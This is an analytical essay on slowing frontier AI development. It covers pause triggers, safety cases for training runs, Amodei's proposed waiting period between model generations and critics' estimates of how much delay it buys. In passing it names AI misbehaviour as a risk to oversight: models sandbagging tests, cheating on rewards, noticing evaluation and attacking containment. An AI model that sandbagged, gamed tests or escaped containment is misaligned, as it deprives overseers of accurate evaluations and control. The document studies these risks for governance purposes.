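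Continuous training would remove only the breaks that happen on their own. A company or regulator could still require a pause after a set amount of computation, on a set date, or when a model reached a set score.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | A test after each fourfold increase | Gains from new tools and instructions |
| Time elapsed | A test every three months | A large gain between two dates |
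| Capability gained | A halt at a set score | Abilities that the score does not reflect |

Anthropic combined the first two in the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute takes account of better algorithms, so a method that achieves the same result with half the computation counts as a doubling. In October 2024 the company kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

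OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework set a shorter interval, requiring tests at least every time effective compute doubled. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company would first fine-tune the model for dangerous capabilities, so that the tests would show what it could do if misused. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared three company policies and found conditions for halting development as well as deployment.

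Suppose a run takes a new model to 100 times the effective compute of the last model tested. Anthropic's rule would require tests at 4, 16 and 64 times the old level, and OpenAI's at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times. In both cases the last test during training would come at 64 times. If the company used its chips at a steady rate, no test would be required during the final 36 per cent of the run, when the model is likely to be most capable.

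Whether that gap is safe depends on how suddenly new abilities appear. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that a model's risks could change over a threefold increase or less, which would make Anthropic's interval too wide. Anthropic tried to allow for surprises by designing its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, but this margin helps only if there is a test for the relevant ability.

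Another proposal would make tests more frequent as training proceeds. The developer would first train the new model with much less compute than the last frontier model used, then pause and look for unexpected progress. Automated checks would then run at shorter and shorter intervals as the new model approached the old one's performance, and training would stop automatically if the results jumped. The proposer argues that prediction error falls early in training but practical abilities may lag behind, so a model could look unremarkable for much of a run and then improve quickly.

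This schedule would put most of the checks where Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules leave the largest gap. It would need tests inexpensive enough to repeat and sensitive enough to show partial progress. It could also fail if a model deliberately underperformed on those tests.

None of these compute rules would apply if a company made its model more capable by giving it better tools. A calendar rule would apply whatever the source of the improvement, but it would trigger the same test after three months of slow progress as after three months of explosive progress. One way around this is to limit how much frontier capability can grow in a year, as OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested. To enforce such a limit, people would have to agree on how to measure capability.

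Capability triggers are the most direct kind, and companies already use some. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a system that reaches the "High" level in an area such as cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. At the higher "Critical" level, it requires them during development too, so the company could have to stop training before it had anything to release.

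Pachocki wants to base shared limits partly on perplexity, in part because it would work however much of the research AI was doing. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit at 0.70 would at least stop developers before they discovered those abilities by accident.

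Such a limit would do little to restrain continuous post-training, because perplexity largely doesn't measure the gains from it. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could achieve, and that as models approach it, smaller falls should bring larger gains in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits would then permit bigger and bigger jumps in intelligence.

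### A safety case for continuing a run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) instead asks developers to justify a training run before it starts. Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because reinforcement learning changes the system during a run, a safety case for training has to show that the company can contain the model, notice misbehaviour and stop in time, whatever the model turns into.

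OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends that developers check tasks and scoring for flaws that would reward cheating, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested, with set levels at which this would block progress. It also recommends that developers use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own containment, so that they find the gaps before a later version does, and keep records of the model's actions in storage that nobody can alter.

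IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several executives, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a run, and each would have a veto. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. The article adds that the executives in charge of a run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

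OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation. thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if companies followed them, but he doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well. He also wants developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if safeguards stopped it, since the attempt would often be the earliest warning.

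### Whether an imposed stop is as good as a natural one

Stopping in the middle of training can preserve much of the benefit of a break between generations. Engineers can save a checkpoint and give testers a fixed model, although the version in use may have changed by the time they finish. When updates are frequent, a company that freezes its model for a week loses only that week's improvements, far less than it would lose by cancelling a whole generation. Its staff and customers can keep using the current version during the freeze.

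Going back to an earlier version is hard because, by the time testers find a fault, the model may have written training data, graded other models' answers or changed the code that directs them. Reloading last month's weights would undo none of this. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track where a misaligned model's output has gone so that they can remove its effects. A company in which models do most of the research would have a lot of output to track.

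A company can stop in the middle of post-training, before a model generation ends. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. It paused because it judged that its monitoring and containment needed more work, but it could have decided to continue.

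This dependence on somebody's judgement is the main weakness of imposed stops. When a training run ends by itself, the new model stays out of use until someone decides to deploy it, so busy or uncertain managers can prevent deployment by doing nothing. If training is continuous and updates are automatic, the model keeps improving until someone decides to interrupt it. OpenAI's automatic pause deals with this for urgent alerts, because the run stops if nobody responds. A regulator could apply the same principle more widely by letting permission to train expire after a fixed time or a fixed gain in capability. The company would then have to justify continuing, even if there had been no alert.

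## The case that a wait between generations buys too little

Several critics of Amodei's waiting period argue that it would slow AI research very little, even if a regulator settled exactly when a model counts as new and held each one back for a fixed time. They accept that there are breaks between models and that a law could lengthen them. But they expect the waits to gain only a few months over the whole course of an intelligence explosion, because a company's staff and older models would keep working during each wait.

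### Four months from a 60-day wait

Gould and Bostock published their estimate of the delay two days after Amodei's essay. They used a simulation from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, that models how quickly AI might progress from helping with research to superintelligence. In the simulation, a 60-day wait before each new model could work on AI research delayed superintelligence by 126 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

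Amodei had written in September that if slowing down added "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Four months is a third of the lower figure, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals, in their current form, would miss his target. They take no position on whether a year or two would be enough.

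The AI Futures Project's simulation measures a model's capability by its effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Training compute grows as companies use more chips for longer. Software efficiency grows as researchers find better methods, at a rate given by

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ difficulty

Further improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises, because researchers find the easier ones first. Research effort depends on the people and AI systems doing the research and the computing power they have for experiments. A more capable model adds to research effort, and progress accelerates if this feedback outweighs the rising difficulty, as in Yudkowsky's 2013 argument.

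A waiting period changes only one of these inputs, the quality of the AI systems that do research. The company has to use the best model it has already deployed instead of its newest one. Gould and Bostock attribute the short delay to the older model being only slightly behind. The company also keeps all its chips. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, the computing power available for experiments heavily limits research effort during takeoff, so a company using slightly worse models with the same chips should lose little time. The group's estimate of how much progress depends on that computing power is based on expert opinion, which it gathered by polling AI researchers.

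Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, gives estimates for two earlier milestones. At the first, AI matches the best human AI researchers and does all AI research itself. At the second, it can do nearly all white-collar work. He assumes the wait begins in January 2027.

| Wait | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
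|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians, and the last is Gould and Bostock's result. Both sets of figures rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also says his estimates are highly uncertain.

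The delay builds up as progress gets faster. Until AI does all AI research, a 14-day or 60-day wait between generations delays a company by roughly the length of a single wait in total, however many models it builds. At least half of the total delay comes after that point. This timing supports the rule, because developers would then have very capable models to study and, without a wait, very little time to study them.

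When Lifland wrote, January 2027 was a month away and Amodei had published only an outline of a law. If Congress took a year to pass one, the wait would cover less of the process and would probably delay it less. Anthropic could start its voluntary 14-day wait immediately, but its competitors would not have to do the same.

### An illustration

A much simpler calculation shows why a wait has a limited effect. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the newest model the company may use. If A(t) is the capability of the newest model on day t, and W is the length of the wait in days, then

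A′(t) = kA(t − W)

The left side is the rate at which capability grows. The right side is a constant, k, multiplied by the capability of the model from W days ago, which has just finished its wait. With no wait, capability grows exponentially, doubling every 30 days if k is (ln 2)/30, or about 0.023 per day.

A 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time to 60 days. To check this, take a capability that doubles every 60 days, A(t) = 2^(t/60). Its growth rate is

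A′(t) = (ln 2)/60 × 2^(t/60)

The other side of the equation is

kA(t − 60) = (ln 2)/30 × 2^((t − 60)/60)

= (ln 2)/30 × ½ × 2^(t/60)

= (ln 2)/60 × 2^(t/60)

The two sides are equal, so the solution works. The company's researchers use a model half as capable as the newest one, so they work at half the speed and each doubling takes twice as long.

At the original rate of growth, a model would fall to a quarter of the newest model's capability in 60 days. With the wait, it falls only to half, because the wait has slowed the newer models too. This slower progress keeps old models useful for longer, which partly offsets the effect of the wait.

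| Wait | Doubling time if research continues on the older model | Capability of the usable model, relative to the newest | Doubling time if all research stopped for one wait per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 100% | 30 days |
| 14 days | 39 days | 78% | 44 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 50% | 90 days |
| 90 days | 72 days | 42% | 120 days |

The last column assumes that the whole company stops work for 60 days and then resumes, which is what a waiting period might seem to mean. That would add 60 days per doubling, but if research continues on the older model, a 60-day wait adds only 30.

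The table also shows diminishing returns. A 60-day wait is just over four times as long as a 14-day one but adds only about three and a half times as much to each doubling. Gould and Bostock's simulation gives nearly the same ratio, since 126 days is 3.4 times 37. The match is partly luck, because the table's ratio depends on the chosen 30-day doubling time. Still, both calculations suggest that the first days of a wait add the most time.

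The illustration omits some things that would make the delay shorter. People still do a good deal of AI research and would keep doing it during a wait. METR reported in November 2026 that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Its range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and it thought that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. If AI has roughly doubled the pace, taking every model away from researchers would only about halve it. Making them use a model that is two months old should slow them far less. The illustration also leaves out the need for experiments, which take time and chips however clever the researcher is.

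Accounting for other omissions would make the delay longer. In an intelligence explosion each doubling would come sooner than the last, and a fixed wait has a proportionally larger effect when growth is fast. By the same equation, a 60-day wait would lengthen a capability doubling time of 180 days by about a fifth, to about 218 days, but would more than triple a doubling time of 10 days, to about 34 days.

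Capability would still grow fast with a 60-day wait between generations, because the wait limits the number of generations per year but not how much each one improves on the last. In the 10-day case, capability would grow about 3.4-fold during every wait. A regulator who only counted models would miss this growth.

The illustration also treats capability as a single number and assumes that the company follows the rule for every small improvement. Both assumptions make the waiting period look more effective. A real company might divide its progress into updates too small to count under the rule, or have a model that is ordinary by most measures but unusually good at AI research.

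### Longer waits and tighter rules

The same equation gives the wait needed for a chosen slowdown. To make capability double every D days instead of every 30, the wait has to be

W = D × log₂(D/30)

A regulator who wanted a large slowdown from waiting periods alone would need very long ones. A 60-day wait between generations halves the speed of progress, but cutting it to a quarter takes 240 days and to an eighth takes 720, so researchers would have to work with models almost two years old.

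The AI Futures Project has briefly discussed a nine-month version, in which only models trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist AI research. In the illustration, capability would then take about 129 days to double, a little over four times as long as with no wait. That would be a substantial slowdown, but the company would never have to stop its research.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) considers a stricter rule that would also stop a company from training its next model during the wait, but decides against it. Her proposal would let training continue but keep a developer from using any checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after it had sent an auditor the checkpoint's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so the developer could not later substitute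 a different model. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

Her first reason for letting training continue is that developers choose which checkpoints to submit for testing, so if every submission halted training, they would submit fewer and testers would see less of how the model was changing. Her second is that researchers would keep finding better methods during the halt. When training resumed, the company could apply them all at once, and capability might jump. The delay would be longer, but the next model would differ more from the last one tested.

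annawang would handle small updates by comparing each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait. A substantial gain would bring the checkpoint's whole model family under the rule. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage. These details would make the rule harder to evade, but they would not slow research much more, because the developer could still use every model that had completed its wait.

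Limits on computing power affect more of the process than a wait does. Cutting a company's research computing power tenfold leaves less for experiments, running AI researchers and training. In a modified version of the AI Futures Project's simulation, such a cut made takeoff about six times slower in the median case, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times. In the illustration above, a wait would have to last about 15 months to slow progress sixfold. The two calculations are too different for a precise comparison, but they help explain why Lifland likes waiting periods but prefers a cap on computing power.

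### Critics who would stop altogether

Häggström calculates, without a simulation, that Anthropic's 14-day waits between generations would add only 84 days in total. He supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude, with one wait for each, before it can no longer stop its AI from becoming more capable and taking control. He also assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that no unused ideas pile up.

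Both suppositions are generous to Anthropic. Häggström thinks six generations may be far too many, and research would in fact continue during the waits. This is why his 84 days is more than twice the 37 that Gould and Bostock found for the same rule. Under his assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from the law would add up to a delay of 360 to 540 days, roughly the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for. In the simulation, the proposal falls well short of that because the older models keep working during the waits.

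Häggström's main objection is moral. Anthropic wants a longer wait but will not adopt one without guarantees that its competitors will too. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour hardly helps and the driver needs to stop. Slowing down does help a driver who can see far enough ahead to brake in time, so whether the comparison holds depends on how much warning tests can give.

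He supports a position its advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have published replies. A company that stopped alone would give up its influence over how others build AI, and it might delay superintelligence by no more than its own lead. Supporters hope that a leading developer's decision to stop would alarm governments and the public in a way that a 14-day wait could not. This effect is hard to estimate with a simulation or an equation, though it may matter more than the direct delay.

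Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about the danger. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down. His overall goal is to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know, with high confidence, how to build it safely.

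He still thinks Amodei's 60 to 90 days would be a good first step, but he objects to treating domestic measures as nearly sufficient. He believes that reducing risk to a very low level would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and that only an international agreement could provide a slowdown that long.

Mowshowitz is also pessimistic about the time available. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns to prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had its analysis of several possible bottlenecks removed from the published report. Outsiders therefore cannot check one of the most important parts of the argument. Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates could be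 wrong, a bottleneck could appear, or companies or governments could choose to stop, but otherwise he expects an outcome that would probably kill everyone.

Mowshowitz criticizes the reasoning behind Amodei's plan more than the number of days. He reads Amodei as believing that good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness could make matters much worse, and that safeguards solve most problems with present systems. But he finds no argument in the essay that the same approach would be enough for superintelligence. If it isn't, a company could work conscientiously through the whole waiting period and still release a model it could not control.

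### Amodei's answers

Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers do, including how they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He believes the right choices can make the risk very small, though not zero. On this view, a slowdown is useful because it gives people time to make those choices well, while a complete halt would give up great benefits to avoid a problem that developers can solve.

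Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would discover this. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would, his objection is mostly about competition, and diplomacy might remove it; otherwise, he thinks the benefits and his confidence in safe development are reason enough to continue.

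Amodei defends short waits by arguing that they keep a new model from starting on its successor immediately. The AI Futures Project's figures don't refute this. In the most explosive mathematical models of recursive self-improvement, each generation takes less time than the last, but a fixed wait sets a minimum time before a new model can help build the next. Gould and Bostock's result concerns the average pace over the whole takeoff. A rule might barely change that average and still prevent the worst case, in which a model builds its successor, and the successor builds another, before anyone has examined either of them. However, 14 days would be a short time to find a subtle fault.

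Amodei also did not propose the wait as a complete plan, and the AI Futures Project's estimates leave out the other powers his outline gives the government. Gould and Bostock's criticism is strongest against Anthropic's 14 days, or against a law that kept the 60-day minimum if the government rarely used its other powers.

In his September essay, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China. That would limit how long any pause could last. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the fear of losing to China rests partly on misleading evidence and could become a permanent excuse for not regulating AI, since someone could always say that the American lead was still too small.

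ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the US. A US law that delayed superintelligence by four months would therefore still leave the US ahead, even if Chinese companies kept up their present pace. A 90-day wait might use up most of the lead, judging by Lifland's estimate of a delay of about five months for white-collar work.

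If American companies produced fewer new models, Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat too, because they would have less to learn from. They train on American models' outputs, copy methods that have already worked, and use similar practice tasks. A ChinaTalk article estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. It concludes that limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate research, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

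These estimates weaken the case against a moderately longer wait, but they do not show that the United States could safely stop alone for several years. Lifland does not claim that it could, which is why his plan depends on an agreement.

### How much time safety work needs

Amodei and his critics differ most over what people would do with extra time and how long it would take them. A few months could be very useful if the main task is to apply known methods more carefully. When Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, it moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Because the rest of the company's research continued, Lifland's modelling suggests that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities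 by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A pause can therefore do some good even if it hardly delays powerful AI.

More staff can fix security flaws sooner, but they may not speed up learning how to align a system far more intelligent than its makers in the same way. Researchers may need ideas that nobody has had yet, and they may have to try several approaches in turn, using what they learn from each to choose the next. Lifland does not believe that people are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align such a system. If he is right, extending a wait from 60 to 90 days would make little difference to the final risk, although it might still prevent accidents along the way.

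AI might shorten the work, because Amodei's waiting period exempts safety research. In the 60-day illustration, safety researchers would always have a model twice as capable as the one capabilities researchers were using. Gould and Bostock's 126 days do not measure this advantage, which could be large if models become good at safety research before they become dangerous. Lifland has taken into account the companies' plans for such research, which he calls "nebulous", and still expects to need many years. People would also have to trust the new model's safety research before they had finished checking whether the model itself was safe.

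Even a delay of a year or two, Amodei's own estimate, would require a much longer wait than he proposes. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, each day of a 60-day wait adds about 2.1 days of delay. If longer waits are no more efficient, a year's delay would require a wait of at least 174 days, nearly twice the upper end of his initial range. An agency could impose a wait that long under the law he outlines. But China trails by six or seven months, so by his rule the United States could delay for a year only if its lead grew or China slowed down as well.

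## How long a generation takes, and whether that time can shrink towards zero

A waiting period between AI generations slows development more when each generation would otherwise take less time. If each successor needs months of training, people will have months between successors even if no law requires it. If AI can shorten training runs to days or hours, only a rule or a company's own decision will keep the breaks long enough to use.

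Generation time, in Ord's sense, includes the search for better methods, pretraining, post-training, testing and the decision to give staff access. AI shortens these stages by different amounts. A model that writes code quickly can speed up the preparations for a training run, but the run itself still takes as long as the chips need to finish the calculations.

### Why retraining slows an explosion without stopping it

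In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers a period after AI has taken over all AI research, when progress comes from better software. He measures software by its efficiency, so software doubles when the same result takes half as much computation. He calls the work a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods.

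Ignoring retraining, Davidson estimates that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. He then adds retraining, so that each turn of the loop consists of improving the software and then training a new model with it. To make the loop run twice as fast, a company has to halve the time that both steps take.

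Five doublings of software efficiency halve the time research takes. The company would normally use a sixth doubling to train a more capable model on the same chips in the same time. If it instead uses that doubling to train an equally capable model, training needs half the computation and takes half as long. The whole loop therefore runs twice as fast after six doublings.

If the pace would double after N software doublings without retraining, it doubles after N + 1 with retraining. For Davidson's median of five doublings, retraining makes acceleration take about 20 per cent longer. If software had to double only once, retraining would make acceleration take twice as long. Retraining therefore has the largest effect in the most explosive scenarios.

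Training runs also keep getting shorter in this analysis. A three-month run would take about 45 days after six software doublings and about 22 days after twelve. Runs can shrink this way only if engineers can keep dividing the work efficiently among their chips. If they can't, Davidson expects retraining to slow an explosion much more.

He also treats research and training as consecutive steps, although in practice they overlap. When Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in late 2026, it continued its smaller-scale research, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). Once the run began, the company could use any better methods it had found during the delay.

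### Sixteen months instead of five

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which gave a much larger delay. The model begins when an AI system that took 100 days to train has just automated all AI research. Algorithmic efficiency then doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. In one version, every better algorithm takes effect immediately, while in the other the system has to train before it benefits.

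The version with training keeps training one system instead of discarding the old model and starting again, much as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. The system still improves slowly at first, because a few more weeks add little to the 100 days of training it already has. Its total effective training grows by about 60 per cent in 60 days, two and a half times in 100 days, and 13-fold in 200 days. (These figures come from the note's table; the note's text gives higher ones for 100 and 200 days.) Continuous training would thus remove the breaks between models, but improvement would still take time.

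The table gives the months from full automation until capability becomes infinite in the model. Davidson expects real progress to reach a limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day initial run | Retraining, 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
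| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Davidson's main comparison, 16 months with retraining against 5 without, assumes three software doublings. The case closest to his median of five gives 27 months against 8. Some of the difference comes from how the company divides its computing power rather than from how long training takes. With retraining, half of the computing power goes to training, leaving only half for research instead of all of it.

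Retraining makes the explosion take roughly three times as long in the spreadsheet, but only 20 per cent longer in the simpler analysis, mainly because the spreadsheet starts with long training runs. In the simpler analysis, a company gradually shortens its runs as progress accelerates, so a 100-day run would be down to about 10 days by the time progress was ten times as fast. In the spreadsheet, the run still takes 100 days at that point, as might happen if a company automated its research suddenly. If the initial run takes 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the length of the explosion.

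Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if frontier training runs still take about three months when AI takes over research. He considers such a fast explosion much more plausible if runs already take a month or less by then. Regulators could therefore treat a fall in training time as an early warning, if companies told them how long the runs took.

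Davidson's estimates leave out improvements that don't require training a new base model, such as post-training and ways to run a model with less compute. If a company halves the compute each AI researcher needs, it can run twice as many copies the same day. Davidson thinks such gains could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining. If these gains alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, the column without retraining gives a rough idea of how fast it might be.

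Ord doubts that the fastest loops could do this alone. An agent can redesign the software around its model in seconds, but if the model stays the same, he expects the gains to run out quickly. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The short loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably have to be combined with the longer ones.

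### When an endless series of generations takes a finite time

Many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous. In a common version, capability A grows at a rate A′ = kAʳ, where k and r are constants. If r is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Few if any researchers expect infinite capability, but many use such models to describe the extremely fast growth that might occur before some limit slows it.

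Ord points out that real feedback loops move in steps, because an improvement has to go all the way round the loop before it can contribute to the next one. He writes the steps as

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where Aₙ is capability after n generations and f(Aₙ) is the gain from the next one. He then places the steps in time. If the nth generation takes Tₙ days, it finishes on day

tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

Ord proves that capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit. If the total is infinite, only a finite number of generations can finish by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is also finite.

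Suppose the first generation takes 90 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is

90 + 45 + 22.5 + … = 90 ÷ (1 − ½) = 180 days

Any number of generations would finish within 180 days. The tenth would take about four hours and the twentieth about 15 seconds. No company could train and install a new frontier model in 15 seconds, so a real explosion would have to depart from this pattern well before the twentieth generation.

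Generations can shrink towards zero length and still take infinitely long in total. If the nth generation took 90/n days, for example, the lengths would be 90, 45, 30, 22.5 days and so on, and their sum would grow without limit.

| Generation length | First four generations, in days | Time for ten generations | Time for endlessly many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous one | 90, 45, 22.5, 11.25 | 179.8 days | 180 days |
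| 90 days divided by the generation's number | 90, 45, 30, 22.5 | 264 days | No limit |
| Half the previous one, but never below 60 days | 90, 60, 60, 60 | 630 days | No limit |

If each generation takes at least 60 days, ten generations take at least 600 days. If the first takes 90 days and the other nine take 60 each, the total is 630. Larger gains from each generation can't bring the total below 600 days, so a minimum generation time rules out an asymptote in Ord's model.

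Ord describes an early example from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, who imagined AI doing the research that doubles the speed of computers. If the first doubling took two years, the AI researchers would then run twice as fast and finish the next in one year, then half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. In reality, each faster chip would be harder to design than the last, and factories would still need time to make it.

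### Fast growth without an asymptote

Growth without an asymptote can still be extremely fast. Ord uses two extreme cases to show how little the gain from each generation affects whether there is an asymptote. In the first, generation n takes time proportional to 1/n and each generation multiplies capability A by 2ᴬ, but growth has no asymptote. In the second, the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability, but growth has an asymptote because generation times shrink very slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n¹·⁰¹.

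If capability starts at 1 and the first generation takes 90 days in both cases, the case without an asymptote is far more dangerous. Capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 8, then to 2,048, and after about 188 days it has 620 digits. In the case with an asymptote, progress would stay slow for most of the roughly 25 years before capability went to infinity. Neither case is realistic, but they show why someone worried about the next few years should care more about how fast capability grows than about whether the equation has an asymptote.

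A minimum generation time, like a waiting period, does not limit how much capability rises with each generation. Suppose each generation takes 60 days and increases capability by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, capability would reach 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after 300 days. People would have a chance to pause after each of the five generations, but by the last one they might be able to infer very little about the new model from their experience with the previous one.

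Ord warns that bigger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI. Measuring how long each generation took would not reveal this danger. A better warning sign is the capability doubling time, which depends on both the length of a generation and the gain it brings:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(new capability ÷ old capability)

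A 60-day generation that doubles capability has a doubling time of 60 days. If it multiplies capability by 16, the doubling time is 15 days. Doubling time can therefore keep falling while generation time stays the same. Regulators would need both figures to know how often they can step in and how much capability may have grown since their last chance to do so.

Ord finds a less extreme course plausible. In it, human research produces steady exponential growth at first, and then AI shortens the generations and growth accelerates. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until capability approaches some ceiling. He thinks a minimum generation length is an especially likely reason for the acceleration to end.

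That may still be too fast for people to manage. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace. With six generations a year, more than a year and a half's worth of human-pace progress would happen between one break and the next.

Ord doesn't analyse waiting periods like the one Amodei proposes, but his results suggest what one could achieve. Older models would go on doing research during a wait, so the delay equation from the earlier illustration fits better than a series of separate steps. Its general form is

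A′(t) = f(A(t − W))

W is again the length of the wait, and f can be almost any rule for how capability speeds up research. Ord notes that a fixed delay rules out an asymptote here too. With a 60-day wait, research in the first 60 days depends only on models already trained when the period began, so it can produce only a finite gain. Research in the next 60 days depends on models from the first 60, so its gain is also finite, and the same is true of each later period.

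By this reasoning, even Anthropic's 14-day wait would prevent an asymptote if it covered every improvement. A longer wait would slow growth further. But an exemption for small updates or better tools would leave a loop with no minimum length, which could keep accelerating. For a law meant to prevent the worst case, having few exemptions would therefore matter more than having a very long wait.

### How long training has taken

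In March 2025, Davidson estimated that a frontier training run takes about three months and that frontier models come one to two years apart. The Associated Press reported that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. A company could therefore lose its lead in the time it takes to train one model.

Older figures come from *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a post written during a 2023 research programme with Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The team started with 746 training runs but kept only the 95 that had the necessary information. Most of the others had no recorded length. The longest of the 95, in 2019, took 4,320 hours, or six months. The average length had neither risen nor fallen over time, although the longest run in each year tended to get longer.

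The post tests a theory of why companies don't train a single model for years. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline, D. If it starts on date S, it has D − S left for training. Starting later leaves less time but lets it buy better chips. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a rate g, the total computation per dollar is proportional to

(D − S) × e^(gS)

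This is largest when D − S = 1/g. Epoch estimated that chips improved at a rate of 0.281 a year, so the longest sensible run would be about 43 months. If algorithms also improve and budgets grow, there is more to gain by waiting, and the limit falls to 5.4 months. The six-month run was slightly longer than that.

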